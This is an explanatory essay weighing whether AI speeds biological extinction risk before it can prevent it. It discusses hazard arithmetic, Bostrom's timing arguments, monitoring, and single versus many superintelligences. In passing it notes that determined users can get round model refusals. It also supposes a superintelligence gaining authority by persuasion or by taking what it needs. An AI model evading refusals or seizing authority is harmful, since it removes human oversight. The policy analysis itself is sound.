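# Whether AI Raises the Risk of Biological Extinction Before It Lowers It

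## The question and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the chance that a disease kills every human being, but researchers disagree about whether it would raise or lower that chance. A pathogen is a virus or organism that causes disease. Biologists can already alter pathogens in the laboratory, and synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, continues to expand what they can make. AI could help people build an engineered pathogen or defend against one. Much of the disagreement is about which it will do first, and the answer affects whether to develop AI faster or slower.

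Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of the argument for quickly building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks. If it arrives before other dangerous technologies, it can help remove the threat from them, whereas if it arrives later, humanity has to survive those technologies first and then superintelligence. He concluded that people should build it "with great care, as soon as possible". His example of another dangerous technology was advanced nanotechnology. In later versions of the argument, the example is engineered pathogens, and proponents hope that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its designers or humanity intend, would shut down dangerous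 research or produce countermeasures that stop any outbreak.

The online essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) makes the opposing argument. AI will speed up science well before it can prevent a plague. Faster science will sooner produce the knowledge needed to make a pathogen that could kill everyone, and people could use that knowledge even if every AI system refused to help them with a weapon. On this view, developing AI faster brings the danger sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it.

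The two sides need not disagree about the long-term outcome. According to the essay, a powerful enough superintelligence could end the biological threat, though this would probably also mean AI control of the world. The two sides disagree mostly about the years before that.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Existential risk is the probability of either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides existential risk into four classes. The first is extinction, and the other three are outcomes in which people survive but civilisation collapses or stalls permanently, reaches full technological power in a bad form that cannot be corrected, or reaches a good position and then ruins it.

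Writers agree less on what makes a catastrophe global. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. The Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) refers to hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) relies on a forecasting tournament about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, or over 80 million people today. So two people who fear a "catastrophic pandemic" may be thinking of events that differ a hundredfold in size.

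A catastrophe can kill most people without causing extinction. If a pandemic killed half of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it would be far worse than any war or plague on record, but about 4 billion people would be left, as many as lived on Earth in the mid-1970s. A pandemic that killed 99% would still leave 80 million. Such an event could become an existential catastrophe without extinction if the survivors never rebuilt, but Bostrom points out that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail.

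The best-known defence of this distinction comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. Bostrom roughly estimates that loss at about 10^16 lives, assuming a population of a billion for the billion years that Earth may stay habitable.

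The distinction matters even to someone who rejects Parfit's weighting, because it changes practical answers. Clancy, an economist of innovation then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster science does more good than harm if it also makes bioterrorism easier. When he leaves out events that end civilisation, the forecast harms are too small to outweigh the historic benefits of science. Once he includes those events, the answer depends on whose forecasts one trusts and how much one values the long-run future.

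### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability of the disaster per year, given that it has not yet happened. Cumulative risk is the probability that the disaster happens at some point during a longer stretch of time. To get from the yearly figures to the cumulative one, add up the hazards for all the years (h₁ for year one, and so on up to year n) and apply this formula:

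cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

Here exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The exponential term is the chance of surviving all n years, so one minus that term is the chance of not surviving them.

Take a hazard of 0.1% a year for 100 years, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. The sum is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The exponential of −0.1 is about 0.905, and the cumulative risk is therefore about 0.095, or 9.5%. It falls a little short of 10% because each year's hazard applies only if the world has got that far. With small sums the correction hardly matters. With large ones it matters a lot:

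| Hazard per year | Years | Sum of hazards | Cumulative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.69 | 50% |

"AI raises the risk" can mean that it raises the yearly risk or that it raises the total, and one can be true without the other. If AI raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1% but shortened the dangerous period from a century to a decade, the total risk would be about the same. The 2026 essay argues that science sped up by AI is more dangerous per unit of time, but allows that the biological risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than the risk in 2126 without it.

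A hazard that never falls is fatal in the end, however small it is. At 0.1% a year the chance of disaster passes one half after about seven centuries and keeps climbing towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build their model on this fact: humanity has a chance of a long future only if the hazard eventually drops towards zero, and fast enough for the sum to stay finite. (They use "cumulative risk" for the sum of hazards itself, so in their paper it can exceed 1.)

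### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about 1 in 1,000,000 per century. Over ten centuries, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000.

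Nuclear war is also a state risk. Unlike the nearly constant asteroid hazard, the nuclear hazard varies with politics, but every year that countries keep large arsenals adds to the total risk.

Transition risk, which many writers call step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another. The standard example is the launch of the first superintelligence. A misaligned system may quickly cause a catastrophe, while an aligned one poses no such threat itself and may be able to remove other threats. Either way, the cumulative risk from the launch stops rising soon afterwards, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* explains. A world that waits thirty years before launching does not accumulate launch risk during that time, and may face less of it if researchers use the delay to learn how to align such a system.

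A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon. A transition risk creates no general presumption for haste or delay, according to the EA Forum entry, so the right pace depends on the particular case. In a debate about the pace of AI, a good deal therefore depends on whether biological risk is a state risk or a transition risk.

The literature classifies biological risk both as a state risk and as a step, or transition, risk, and it does not fit neatly into either category. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists natural pandemics among the state risks and synthetic biology among the step risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) count a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as a feature of a state of technology. In conference slides on the same work, they give a virology laboratory at the research frontier as an example of transition risk (Trammell and Aschenbrenner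 2025).

These classifications are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. A new discovery is a step. The experiment behind it may go wrong, but that danger ends with the experiment. The discovery also leaves behind a capability, and living with that capability is a state, because people do not forget how to do something once they have published it. Similarly, in Clancy's model, the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps at some point in the near future and stays higher during what he calls the "time of perils".

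Suppose a line of research carries a one-off 0.1% chance of a fatal accident, and the capability it creates adds 0.05% a year until someone finds a defence. After two years the capability has contributed as much risk as the research. After twenty years it has contributed ten times as much, and the cumulative risk from both is about 1.1%. The pace of science affects these two risks differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that running the same experiments sooner leaves their combined risk unchanged if each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way. The risk from the capability depends on how many years pass before there is an adequate defence, and on how dangerous those years are.

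### Why biology in particular

Biology figures more in arguments about hurrying superintelligence than asteroids or nuclear weapons do. The 2026 essay calls synthetic biology the biggest extinction risk apart from superintelligence, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts biological weapons first among the things people might do with powerful AI. Whether a pathogen could kill everyone is a separate and contested question.

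Pathogens copy themselves and spread from person to person, so the eventual harm depends little on how much someone released, whereas more damage from bombs takes more bombs. If one case doubled 33 times, the number of cases would exceed the world's population. No real epidemic doubles unhindered for that long, because people change their behaviour and fewer uninfected people remain, but this potential for growth is why a small group could cause widespread harm. The Future of Humanity Institute adds that natural selection limits how destructive natural pathogens become, and that deliberate design might get past those limits.

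Research into how a virus spreads or escapes immunity helps vaccine makers, but it could also help someone who wants to cause harm. The mathematician John von Neumann made the point more generally in a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, writing that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy could hold back dangerous knowledge for perhaps five years. Clancy finds that more reassuring than von Neumann did, because a delay of a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform defence.

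Finally, the range of possible actors is wide. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can guard. The Future of Humanity Institute expects the knowledge and equipment for engineering viruses to be modest by comparison. Four types of actor come up in the literature:

- **States** have the money and the scientists. Their restraint comes from self-interest, as a pathogen that kills everyone also kills their own people. One reader who commented on the 2026 essay guesses that states have been able to build a world-ending pathogen for decades and have never wanted to.
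- **Groups** have fewer resources, and some lack that restraint. The same discussion brings up Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, as an organisation that hoped to end the world.
- **Individuals** have the least to work with, but there are billions of them, and it takes only one who is both able and willing.
- **Careless laboratories** need no bad intent at all. An accident during legitimate or military research would be enough.

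A safeguard against one of these dangers may not work against another. The threat of retaliation can deter a government but can't prevent an accident, and laboratory safety rules help with accidents but don't stop a person working in secret. AI is relevant because the skill required has been a large part of the barrier to making biological weapons. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which found that past weapons programmes struggled mainly with doing the biology, more than with getting the materials.

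### The transition period

The transition period is the time between the arrival of AI that notably speeds up biology and the arrival of AI that can prevent a biological extinction. The term is easily confused with transition risk, but much of the biological danger during this period is state risk, because it grows with every year that people have the first kind of AI without the second.

There is no agreed start to the period. "Notably" is a matter of degree, and the danger may not begin when the speed-up does. According to the 2026 essay, humanity currently has almost no ability to make an extinction-level pathogen, so AI would create a risk where hardly any existed. The commenter who thinks states have that ability would say that the danger is decades old and that AI mainly changes who can pose it.

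Estimates of the transition period's length run from almost nothing to decades. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. The transition period could still be long, because AI can speed up biology long before it matches humans in all areas. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress happening in a decade, and the 2026 essay uses the same ratio to suggest that knowledge otherwise a hundred years away could arrive by 2036.

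The end of the period is the hardest part to define, because it depends on what prevention requires. In the 2026 essay, the period ends only when AI controls all of science or all of society. Some of its readers think that better disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and AI built specifically for defence could reduce the danger much earlier, with people still in charge. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats it as nearly true by definition that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. But a society that had such a system and declined to give it the authority it needed to prevent an extinction would still face the danger.

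## The claim that aligned superintelligence would lower extinction risk

The argument for building superintelligence early has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction risks other than AI are substantial and growing.
2. An aligned superintelligence could reduce them greatly.
3. The reduction would last.
4. Therefore, delaying an aligned superintelligence has a cost in extinction risk.

The conclusion considers only the harm of delay. Delay also has a benefit if researchers can use the time to make superintelligence safer, so a person can accept every step of the argument and still prefer to go slowly.

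How much extinction risk a delay adds depends on how much risk the superintelligence would remove. Suppose that dangers other than AI pose a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and that an aligned superintelligence would cut this to 0.01%. A ten-year delay would then add about 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk. If both annual risks were a hundred times smaller, the same delay would add about 0.009 points.

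The conclusion fails without the third premise. Suppose the protection lasted only fifty years and the hazard then returned to 0.1%. The total risk up to 2200 would be the same whether the fifty safer years began in 2030 or 2040, since humanity would live through the same number of dangerous years either way. Delay adds to the total risk only if the protection is permanent or lasts until something better replaces it. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that risk will fall and stay low.

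The first premise depends on dangers that people create, since natural dangers give it little support. The asteroid risk, for example, is about one in a million per century, far too small to justify hurrying. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, judges that further breakthroughs will likely make possible weapons even more devastating than nuclear bombs. That is a reasonable reading of the past century, but it doesn't establish whether the yearly risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, and the expected harm from delay varies just as widely.

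### How the argument developed

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, considered AI both as a danger and as a possible help against other dangers. He began by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. His warning also applies to the hope that AI could reduce other dangers, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence prevent a pandemic.

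In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the argument about the order in which technologies arrive. He claims in Chapter 14 that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, because it could deploy countermeasures. For man-made risks, he relies on the reasoning in his 2003 paper that superintelligence should arrive before a dangerous technology such as advanced nanotechnology.

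Either speeding up superintelligence or delaying the other technology could produce that order. The chapter also discusses differential technological development, which allows for both because it means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Engineered pathogens are a harder case because AI and biology don't advance independently. If AI speeds up biology, then developing superintelligence sooner also brings engineered pathogens sooner.

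Bostrom's preference about order did not make him want superintelligence as soon as possible. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book for an online reading group, he thought that faster computer hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and that this was probably bad, largely because he considered the state risks of waiting low compared with the step risk from AI itself.

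Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same notes, questioned whether the risks of waiting are low. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet they have found no trace of another civilisation. At least one step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very hard. This step is known as the Great Filter. It may lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins. If it lies ahead, it is probably something that destroys civilisations like ours. A runaway AI is a poor candidate, since an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. In that case, dangers that come before AI are more likely candidates.

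The reading group's commenters found gaps in this argument. An AI could destroy its makers and never leave the planet. One commenter thought the known dangers, even together, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and concluded that the filter is more likely behind us. Amodei had allowed that the known dangers might not be enough, and said that people should then worry more about dangers nobody has thought of. This gives some support to the first premise, but very little to the claim that engineered pathogens in particular are a large extinction risk.

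*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), the most recent version of the argument, compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising chance of death each day. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient may still do well to wait a while if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, a game that people can simply decline to play.

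The analogy works best for individual people. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will die of something unless medicine changes radically. In that sense, each person has a fatal condition. But humanity can outlive all its present members because births replace deaths, so the species' only disease is the background extinction risk. If that risk is small, the case for surgery is much weaker.

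Bostrom openly adopts a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist, rather than an impersonal one, which also counts future generations. His numerical model therefore measures the life expectancy of people now alive. In the copy of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, he adds that a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk "might never get done". He calls his main result, that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, "clear" in the working paper but only "plausible" in the LessWrong copy.

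Even a person-affecting view need not always favour speed. *Superintelligence 27* points out that once people have a reasonable chance of very long lives, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe. Better medicine would therefore make existing people more careful about gambling on AI. The surgery analogy is relevant to extinction mainly because of one of its secondary claims, that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons.

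### What a superintelligence would need besides intelligence

A superintelligence might protect people from a pathogen by designing countermeasures quickly, detecting dangerous work, helping states coordinate, or improving physical protection. Each of these requires more than intelligence.

Designing a medical countermeasure can take far less time than testing and manufacturing it. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first people outside clinical trials did not receive it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. A superintelligence might predict safety well enough to replace some of the trials, though a regulator would have to accept its predictions. It would still need factories, raw materials and people willing to take what it made. If cases doubled every three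 days unhindered, one case would grow past the world's population in 33 doublings, or about a hundred days. A real outbreak would be slower, but a defence that relied on building factories after the first case would probably still come too late for many people. Somebody would have to build the factories beforehand and pay for them in years without an outbreak.

An AI can't detect dangerous work in laboratory records it has never seen, and a government that refuses inspectors can keep its records closed. Someone also needs legal authority to act on a warning. Even a very accurate monitor would put many innocent people under suspicion. If it watched a million people who work in biology, ten of whom were dangerous, and found all ten while wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the others, it would flag about a thousand innocent people, a hundred for every real threat. A more intelligent system would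 make fewer mistakes with the same data, but the public would have to tolerate those that remained.

The main difficulty in coordinating states is getting their consent. A superintelligence could suggest terms that suit every side and find ways for each country to check that the others comply. But governments would have to allow the checks and trust a system that a rival may have built. A government that considers a secret weapons programme vital to its security may refuse the treaty even if it fully understands it.

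Physical protection, such as cleaner indoor air, requires the least from people. It works regardless of the intentions of whoever released the pathogen, and it involves no surveillance. But it needs construction and upkeep on a huge scale, which take money and political support. One commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* thinks COVID-19 should have led to major investment in air filtering and in monitoring sewage for new pathogens. For the most part, it did not. The commenter adds that the United States came out of the pandemic with less trust in its health authorities, smaller budgets and weaker defences. People had already thought of air filtering without the help of a superintelligence, so a lack of ideas can't explain the failure.

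Bostrom's second premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about what a superintelligence could do once it had resources and authority than about what it would do on arrival. People could grant it both, but that may take years. It could get them faster by persuading people very effectively or by taking what it needs, but people would then have less control over the outcome.

### Human control and near-zero risk

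The 2026 essay argues that this loss of control is unavoidable if biological extinction risk is to fall to nearly zero. People can hardly advance biology without also learning the dangerous parts, so it would have to be impossible for any human to turn biological knowledge into a weapon. The essay identifies only two ways to do this, and humans lose control in both: AI does all the science without human participation, or it has totalitarian control over society.

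The essay describes one way out, in which an elected government controls the AI and the AI completely directs everybody else's lives. People would have a say only when they voted. According to the essay, there are much worse outcomes, but this one is neither happy nor at all likely.

Bostrom (2019) had already described the problem more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

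Bostrom's example is a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough to make a nuclear weapon, without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Keeping the method secret would fail, because other physicists would discover it too. Governments would have to ban glass or electricity and enforce the ban with informants, raids and constant surveillance. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions and fight nuclear civil wars until hardly anyone can assemble a bomb.

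The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
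- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Most act largely from self-interest, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. That is well below extinction, so a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe would need separate support.

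Both works conclude that full protection requires extraordinary powers over what people do. Bostrom thinks civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to have a general ability to handle black balls, in some scenarios before anyone makes the dangerous invention. The works differ on who would hold these powers. Bostrom writes of policing and governance, which human institutions could in principle run, perhaps with AI as a tool. The 2026 essay predicts that AI will make governments' job harder unless AI is also in control. Bostrom also says the danger could end without tighter control, if protective technology made it reasonably affordable to stop the weapon from causing unacceptable damage.

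The essay shows a conflict between human control and the complete elimination of risk, but the second premise of the argument for early arrival requires only a large reduction. Cutting a hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, for example, would lower the cumulative risk over a thousand years from 63% to 9.5%. The remaining risk would still be substantial, and humanity would eventually have to reduce the hazard further to have a long future, but it would have centuries to do so. People can therefore keep a fair amount of control and still get much of the benefit, provided that moderate measures can reduce the hazard by that much.

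### Monitoring, checks and defences

Critics of the essay have suggested several kinds of moderate measures. One commenter accepts most of its analysis but objects to framing the choice as whether or not to accelerate AI. The commenter suggests that developers could steer AI towards defence and early detection of biological danger, using systems that outsiders could verify can only monitor biology. The commenter thinks such measures would provide a lot more time, though probably not an unlimited amount.

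Bostrom gives examples of limited control. Governments could require background checks in some laboratories, license amateur biologists, and restrict access to some advanced instruments. A small number of closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. He says such measures give partial protection against some black balls. They would mainly affect people who work with biology and would leave most of life alone.

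Whether monitoring can stay this narrow depends on whether biological weapons require something that is hard to get. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, and by Bostrom's count nine states have the bomb and no other group is believed to have had one. In his imaginary history, nothing needed for the bomb was hard to get, so controls spread from physics departments to window panes. Biology now seems to lie between the two, because an attacker needs skills and equipment that most people don't have. If AI and cheaper equipment remove that barrier, monitors would have to watch more people and more ordinary purchases to give the same protection. Monitoring only biology is therefore a good answer to the essay for some years, but perhaps not permanently.

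The other worry about monitoring is that whoever runs it could abuse it. The commenter who proposes narrow monitoring also proposes checks and balances. For example, courts might approve searches, and several countries might have to agree before anyone could extend the system to a new purpose. Another commenter on the essay asks to whom the superintelligence would be aligned, and how anyone could be sure that a government with such a system would not do terrible things with it. The checks must be able to stop the operator without switching off the protection, even when the operator has a superintelligence and the court does not. Giving the court its own AI adviser helps only if that adviser is independent. Democracies already manage a weaker version of this problem with their police and intelligence services, with mixed results, so it is hardly hopeless, but no state has tried to check a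 power this large.

Strong defences would avoid much of the problem. If a pathogen could no longer spread through buildings, or if everyone could get a cure in time, the ability to make such a pathogen would matter less and people would have less reason to watch biologists. Whether attack or defence is easier therefore matters to the claim about control, because a weapon can cause extinction only if it works against whatever protection people have by then. The essay sets this question aside on the grounds that advancing knowledge will make it possible to build such a weapon in any case. That is true, but it doesn't establish that the weapon would overcome those protections.

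Some commenters find encouragement in computer security. Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, can find a great many flaws in software, and one commenter argues that even a short head start would let defenders repair every flaw it finds. Another thinks that defence wins in computer security but that nobody knows whether it does in biology, where the early signs are discouraging. A programmer can send out a repair in an afternoon, but nobody can update human bodies that way, and the same commenter adds that defenders would have to protect basically all life on Earth. If AI defences strong enough to make policing unnecessary are possible, they would probably require something like a global construction programme.

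One commenter replies that the essay assumes AI speeds up biology but not "the machinery for managing bio research". AI could speed up the work of inspectors as well as biologists. But inspectors also need laws, budgets and agreements between countries, and there is no obvious reason to expect these to advance as fast as AI research. Better tools could therefore reduce how far oversight lags behind biology, but not eliminate the lag.

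### One dominant system or many

The argument so far has assumed a single aligned superintelligence. Writers on the subject use "singleton" for a world in which one power makes the most important decisions, and "multipolar" for one in which several powers compete. The case for early arrival is very different in the two worlds, because alignment can mean obedience to an owner, and many aligned systems may serve owners who disagree with one another.

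Bostrom's three features of the semi-anarchic condition help to show the difference:

| Feature | One dominant aligned system | Many aligned systems with different owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited preventive policing | The system could stop dangerous work anywhere, if it had access and authority | Each system can police only where its owner has power |
| Limited global governance | The system could enforce common rules | The owners still have to agree on rules and keep to them |
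| Diverse motives | People keep their motives but find it harder to act on the worst ones | Each owner, whatever their motives, has a very capable helper |

In the right-hand column, alignment does not remove the problem and may make it worse, because a system aligned with a murderous owner does exactly what that owner wants. Nielsen (2025) similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people, rather than whether it escapes their control.

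The risk also depends on how many people own such a system. Suppose each owner has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of using their system to cause an extinction. With one owner, the hazard is 0.001% a year. With a thousand independent owners, it is about 1% a year, and the cumulative risk would pass one half within seventy years. The risk could be lower than this, because owners who want to live could use their own systems to defend everyone. That would work well if defence were easier than attack, but if attack were easier, 999 careful owners might not be able to stop a careless one from causing an extinction.

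Owners could also agree to forbid dangerous work and let their systems enforce the ban. If the agreement covered every capable system, it would provide much of the protection of a singleton without giving one company or government control of the world. But the argument for early arrival would then also depend on the owners reaching such an agreement in time and keeping it. Building superintelligence sooner does not obviously make that more likely, and a race to build it first could make it less likely.

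A single dominant AI system would offer the most protection against engineered pathogens, but its failure would also do the most damage. If its designers had made a subtle mistake, or the people directing it turned out to be cruel, nobody else would be strong enough to correct it.

*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's view that a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise to superintelligence, may give people better control but also makes a multipolar outcome more likely. Someone who is relaxed about AI because they expect gradual progress should therefore expect many systems with many owners. They can't easily count on the protection promised in the scenario where one system pulls far ahead. The case for protection is weakest if developers release superintelligence for anyone to run. As the commenter who asked about alignment observes, a lot would then depend on whether attack or defence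 was easier, however well each copy obeyed its user.

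## The claim that AI raises biological risk first

The argument against hurrying, which *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* makes, depends on five premises, the last of which the essay leaves unstated:

1. Nobody can make an extinction-level pathogen today, because biology isn't advanced enough.
2. Progress in biology will eventually make such a pathogen possible, and people can't have the useful progress without the dangerous part.
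3. AI will speed up biology.
4. It will do so well before any AI can reliably prevent a biological extinction.
5. Oversight and defence won't speed up as much as biology does.

If all five are true, advancing AI raises the risk of biological extinction for some time before it can lower it. The essay uses this conclusion against the argument that people should hurry AI to reduce biological risk. It compares this with the argument for hurrying AI to improve medicine. In the essay's view, the medical argument leaves out the risk of extinction, but AI really could improve medicine, whereas hurrying AI to reduce biological risk may not reduce it.

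### Direct help and general progress

AI could add to the danger in two ways. It could help a person directly, for example by answering questions or planning work. Uplift is the technical term for the ability this adds beyond what the person could do with other tools. AI could also advance biology as a whole, so that a person could later do harm using published knowledge, without AI's help.

Some people hope to avoid the danger by building models that speed up defensive research but refuse to help with weapons. The essay raises two problems with relying on refusals to prevent direct help, and calls both minor. Refusals are unreliable, because a determined user needs to find only one gap that the developer missed. And even if the leading developer closed every gap, at least one competitor probably wouldn't.

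The essay calls general progress the fatal problem because it would remain even if models refused every request they should. For example, a university team might use AI to learn how the immune system recognises a family of viruses, in order to make a vaccine. The AI is right to help, and a journal publishes the results. A few years later, someone with worse intentions could use those results to cause harm, even though no one had asked a model for anything it should have refused.

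The essay gives the example of an evil scientist who wants to kill everyone. In 2026 the scientist fails, even with the best training in the world, because the necessary science doesn't exist. Each general scientific advance brings the scientist closer to success, no matter who makes it or why.

"Minor" here refers more to how easily a problem can be fixed than to how much harm it could do. For a pandemic that killed millions, direct help could well be the larger danger, since an attacker might need only what some specialists already know. For extinction, premise 1 implies that a model that only passed on existing knowledge would not be enough. But once AI can make discoveries itself, a user could ask it for the missing science, and a refusal would block that request. Refusals therefore probably matter more than the essay's ranking suggests, although they would not stop other laboratories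 from later publishing the same science for good reasons.

### A century of progress in ten years

The essay's date of 2036 for the knowledge to make an extinction-level pathogen comes from a single division:

years until the ability arrives = years of ordinary progress needed ÷ speed-up

In this example, the knowledge is at most 100 years away at the ordinary pace of progress, so a tenfold speed-up would produce it within ten years. If it were only forty years away at the ordinary pace, it would arrive in four years, by 2030.

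Research as a whole can go ten times as fast only if almost every part of it speeds up. Suppose AI made 80% of the work ten times as fast, but the other 20%, such as waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, took as long as it does now. A century of progress would then take 100 × (0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2) = 28 years, and the ability would arrive in 2054. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the rest would take 20 years. The 2036 date therefore depends on a very strong version of premise 3, though a weaker version would still bring the danger forward by decades.

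Compression also reduces the warning time. The essay's concern is the gap between the moment when top scientists foresee a dangerous technology and the moment when anyone can build it in a garage. Suppose that gap is twenty years at the ordinary pace, and that a government needs five years to pass a law and train inspectors. The inspectors then start work with fifteen years to spare. If research speeds up tenfold and legislation does not, the gap shrinks to two years and the inspectors start three years late, even though scientists make the same discoveries.

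### How much risk a new ability creates

The essay sets aside the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing it. It argues that a risk has risen if it goes from zero to nonzero, whichever side has the advantage. It compares this to nuclear winter, which was impossible in 1900 because nobody knew how to build nuclear weapons.

That establishes that some risk appears. It doesn't establish how much, and a decision about the pace of AI needs the amount. A simple way to estimate the yearly risk is to multiply three numbers:

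- how many people could make and release such a pathogen
- the chance that each of them tries in a given year
- the chance that an attempt gets past every defence and kills everyone

Suppose a thousand people have the ability to launch a biological attack meant to cause extinction, and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. If half of all attempts would succeed, the risk is 0.05% a year, or about 0.5% over a decade. If good defences cut the chance of success to one in 10,000, the risk is 0.00001% a year, or 0.0001% over a decade. The larger risk is five thousand times the smaller, and only the larger would be a serious reason to change the pace of AI. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which largely determines an attempt's chance of success.

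According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and more people have advanced expertise than 25 years ago. Yet biological attacks are extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

This is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose an average of 100,000 such experts were at work over those 25 years, or 2.5 million person-years. If each had a one in 2.5 million chance per year of attempting mass murder with a pathogen, we would expect one attempt, and there would be a 37% chance of none. Twenty-five years without an attempt is therefore quite compatible with that rate. But if 100,000 people could make an extinction-level pathogen, the same rate would mean a 4% chance of an attempt every year. The record is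 good evidence that willing experts are rare, but much weaker evidence that the world would be safe if very many people had the ability.

### Risk per year and risk per discovery

The essay's minimum claim is that sped-up science is more dangerous per year, though AI scientists might be safer than human ones for a given amount of research. The table below shows how far risk per year and risk per amount of research can diverge. It assumes, for illustration, that each year's worth of ordinary progress carries a 0.02% risk of extinction when humans do the research.

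| Who does a century's worth of research | Risk per year's worth of ordinary progress | Risk per calendar year | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans, in 100 years | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| AI, in 10 years, as safe as humans | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| AI, in 10 years, twice as safe | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| AI, in 10 years, twenty times as safe | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If AI makes discoveries ten times as fast as humans and is twice as safe per discovery, the yearly risk is five times as high but the total risk is half as high. If it is twenty times as safe, the yearly risk falls too. So the essay's minimum claim holds only if the speed-up is greater than the improvement in safety.

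AI might reduce the risk of laboratory accidents twentyfold, since it could follow every safety rule without getting tired. But the essay is mainly about the risk from what people do with knowledge once they have it, which doesn't depend on how carefully the AI acquired it. To reduce that risk twentyfold, AI would have to avoid making most of the dangerous discoveries.

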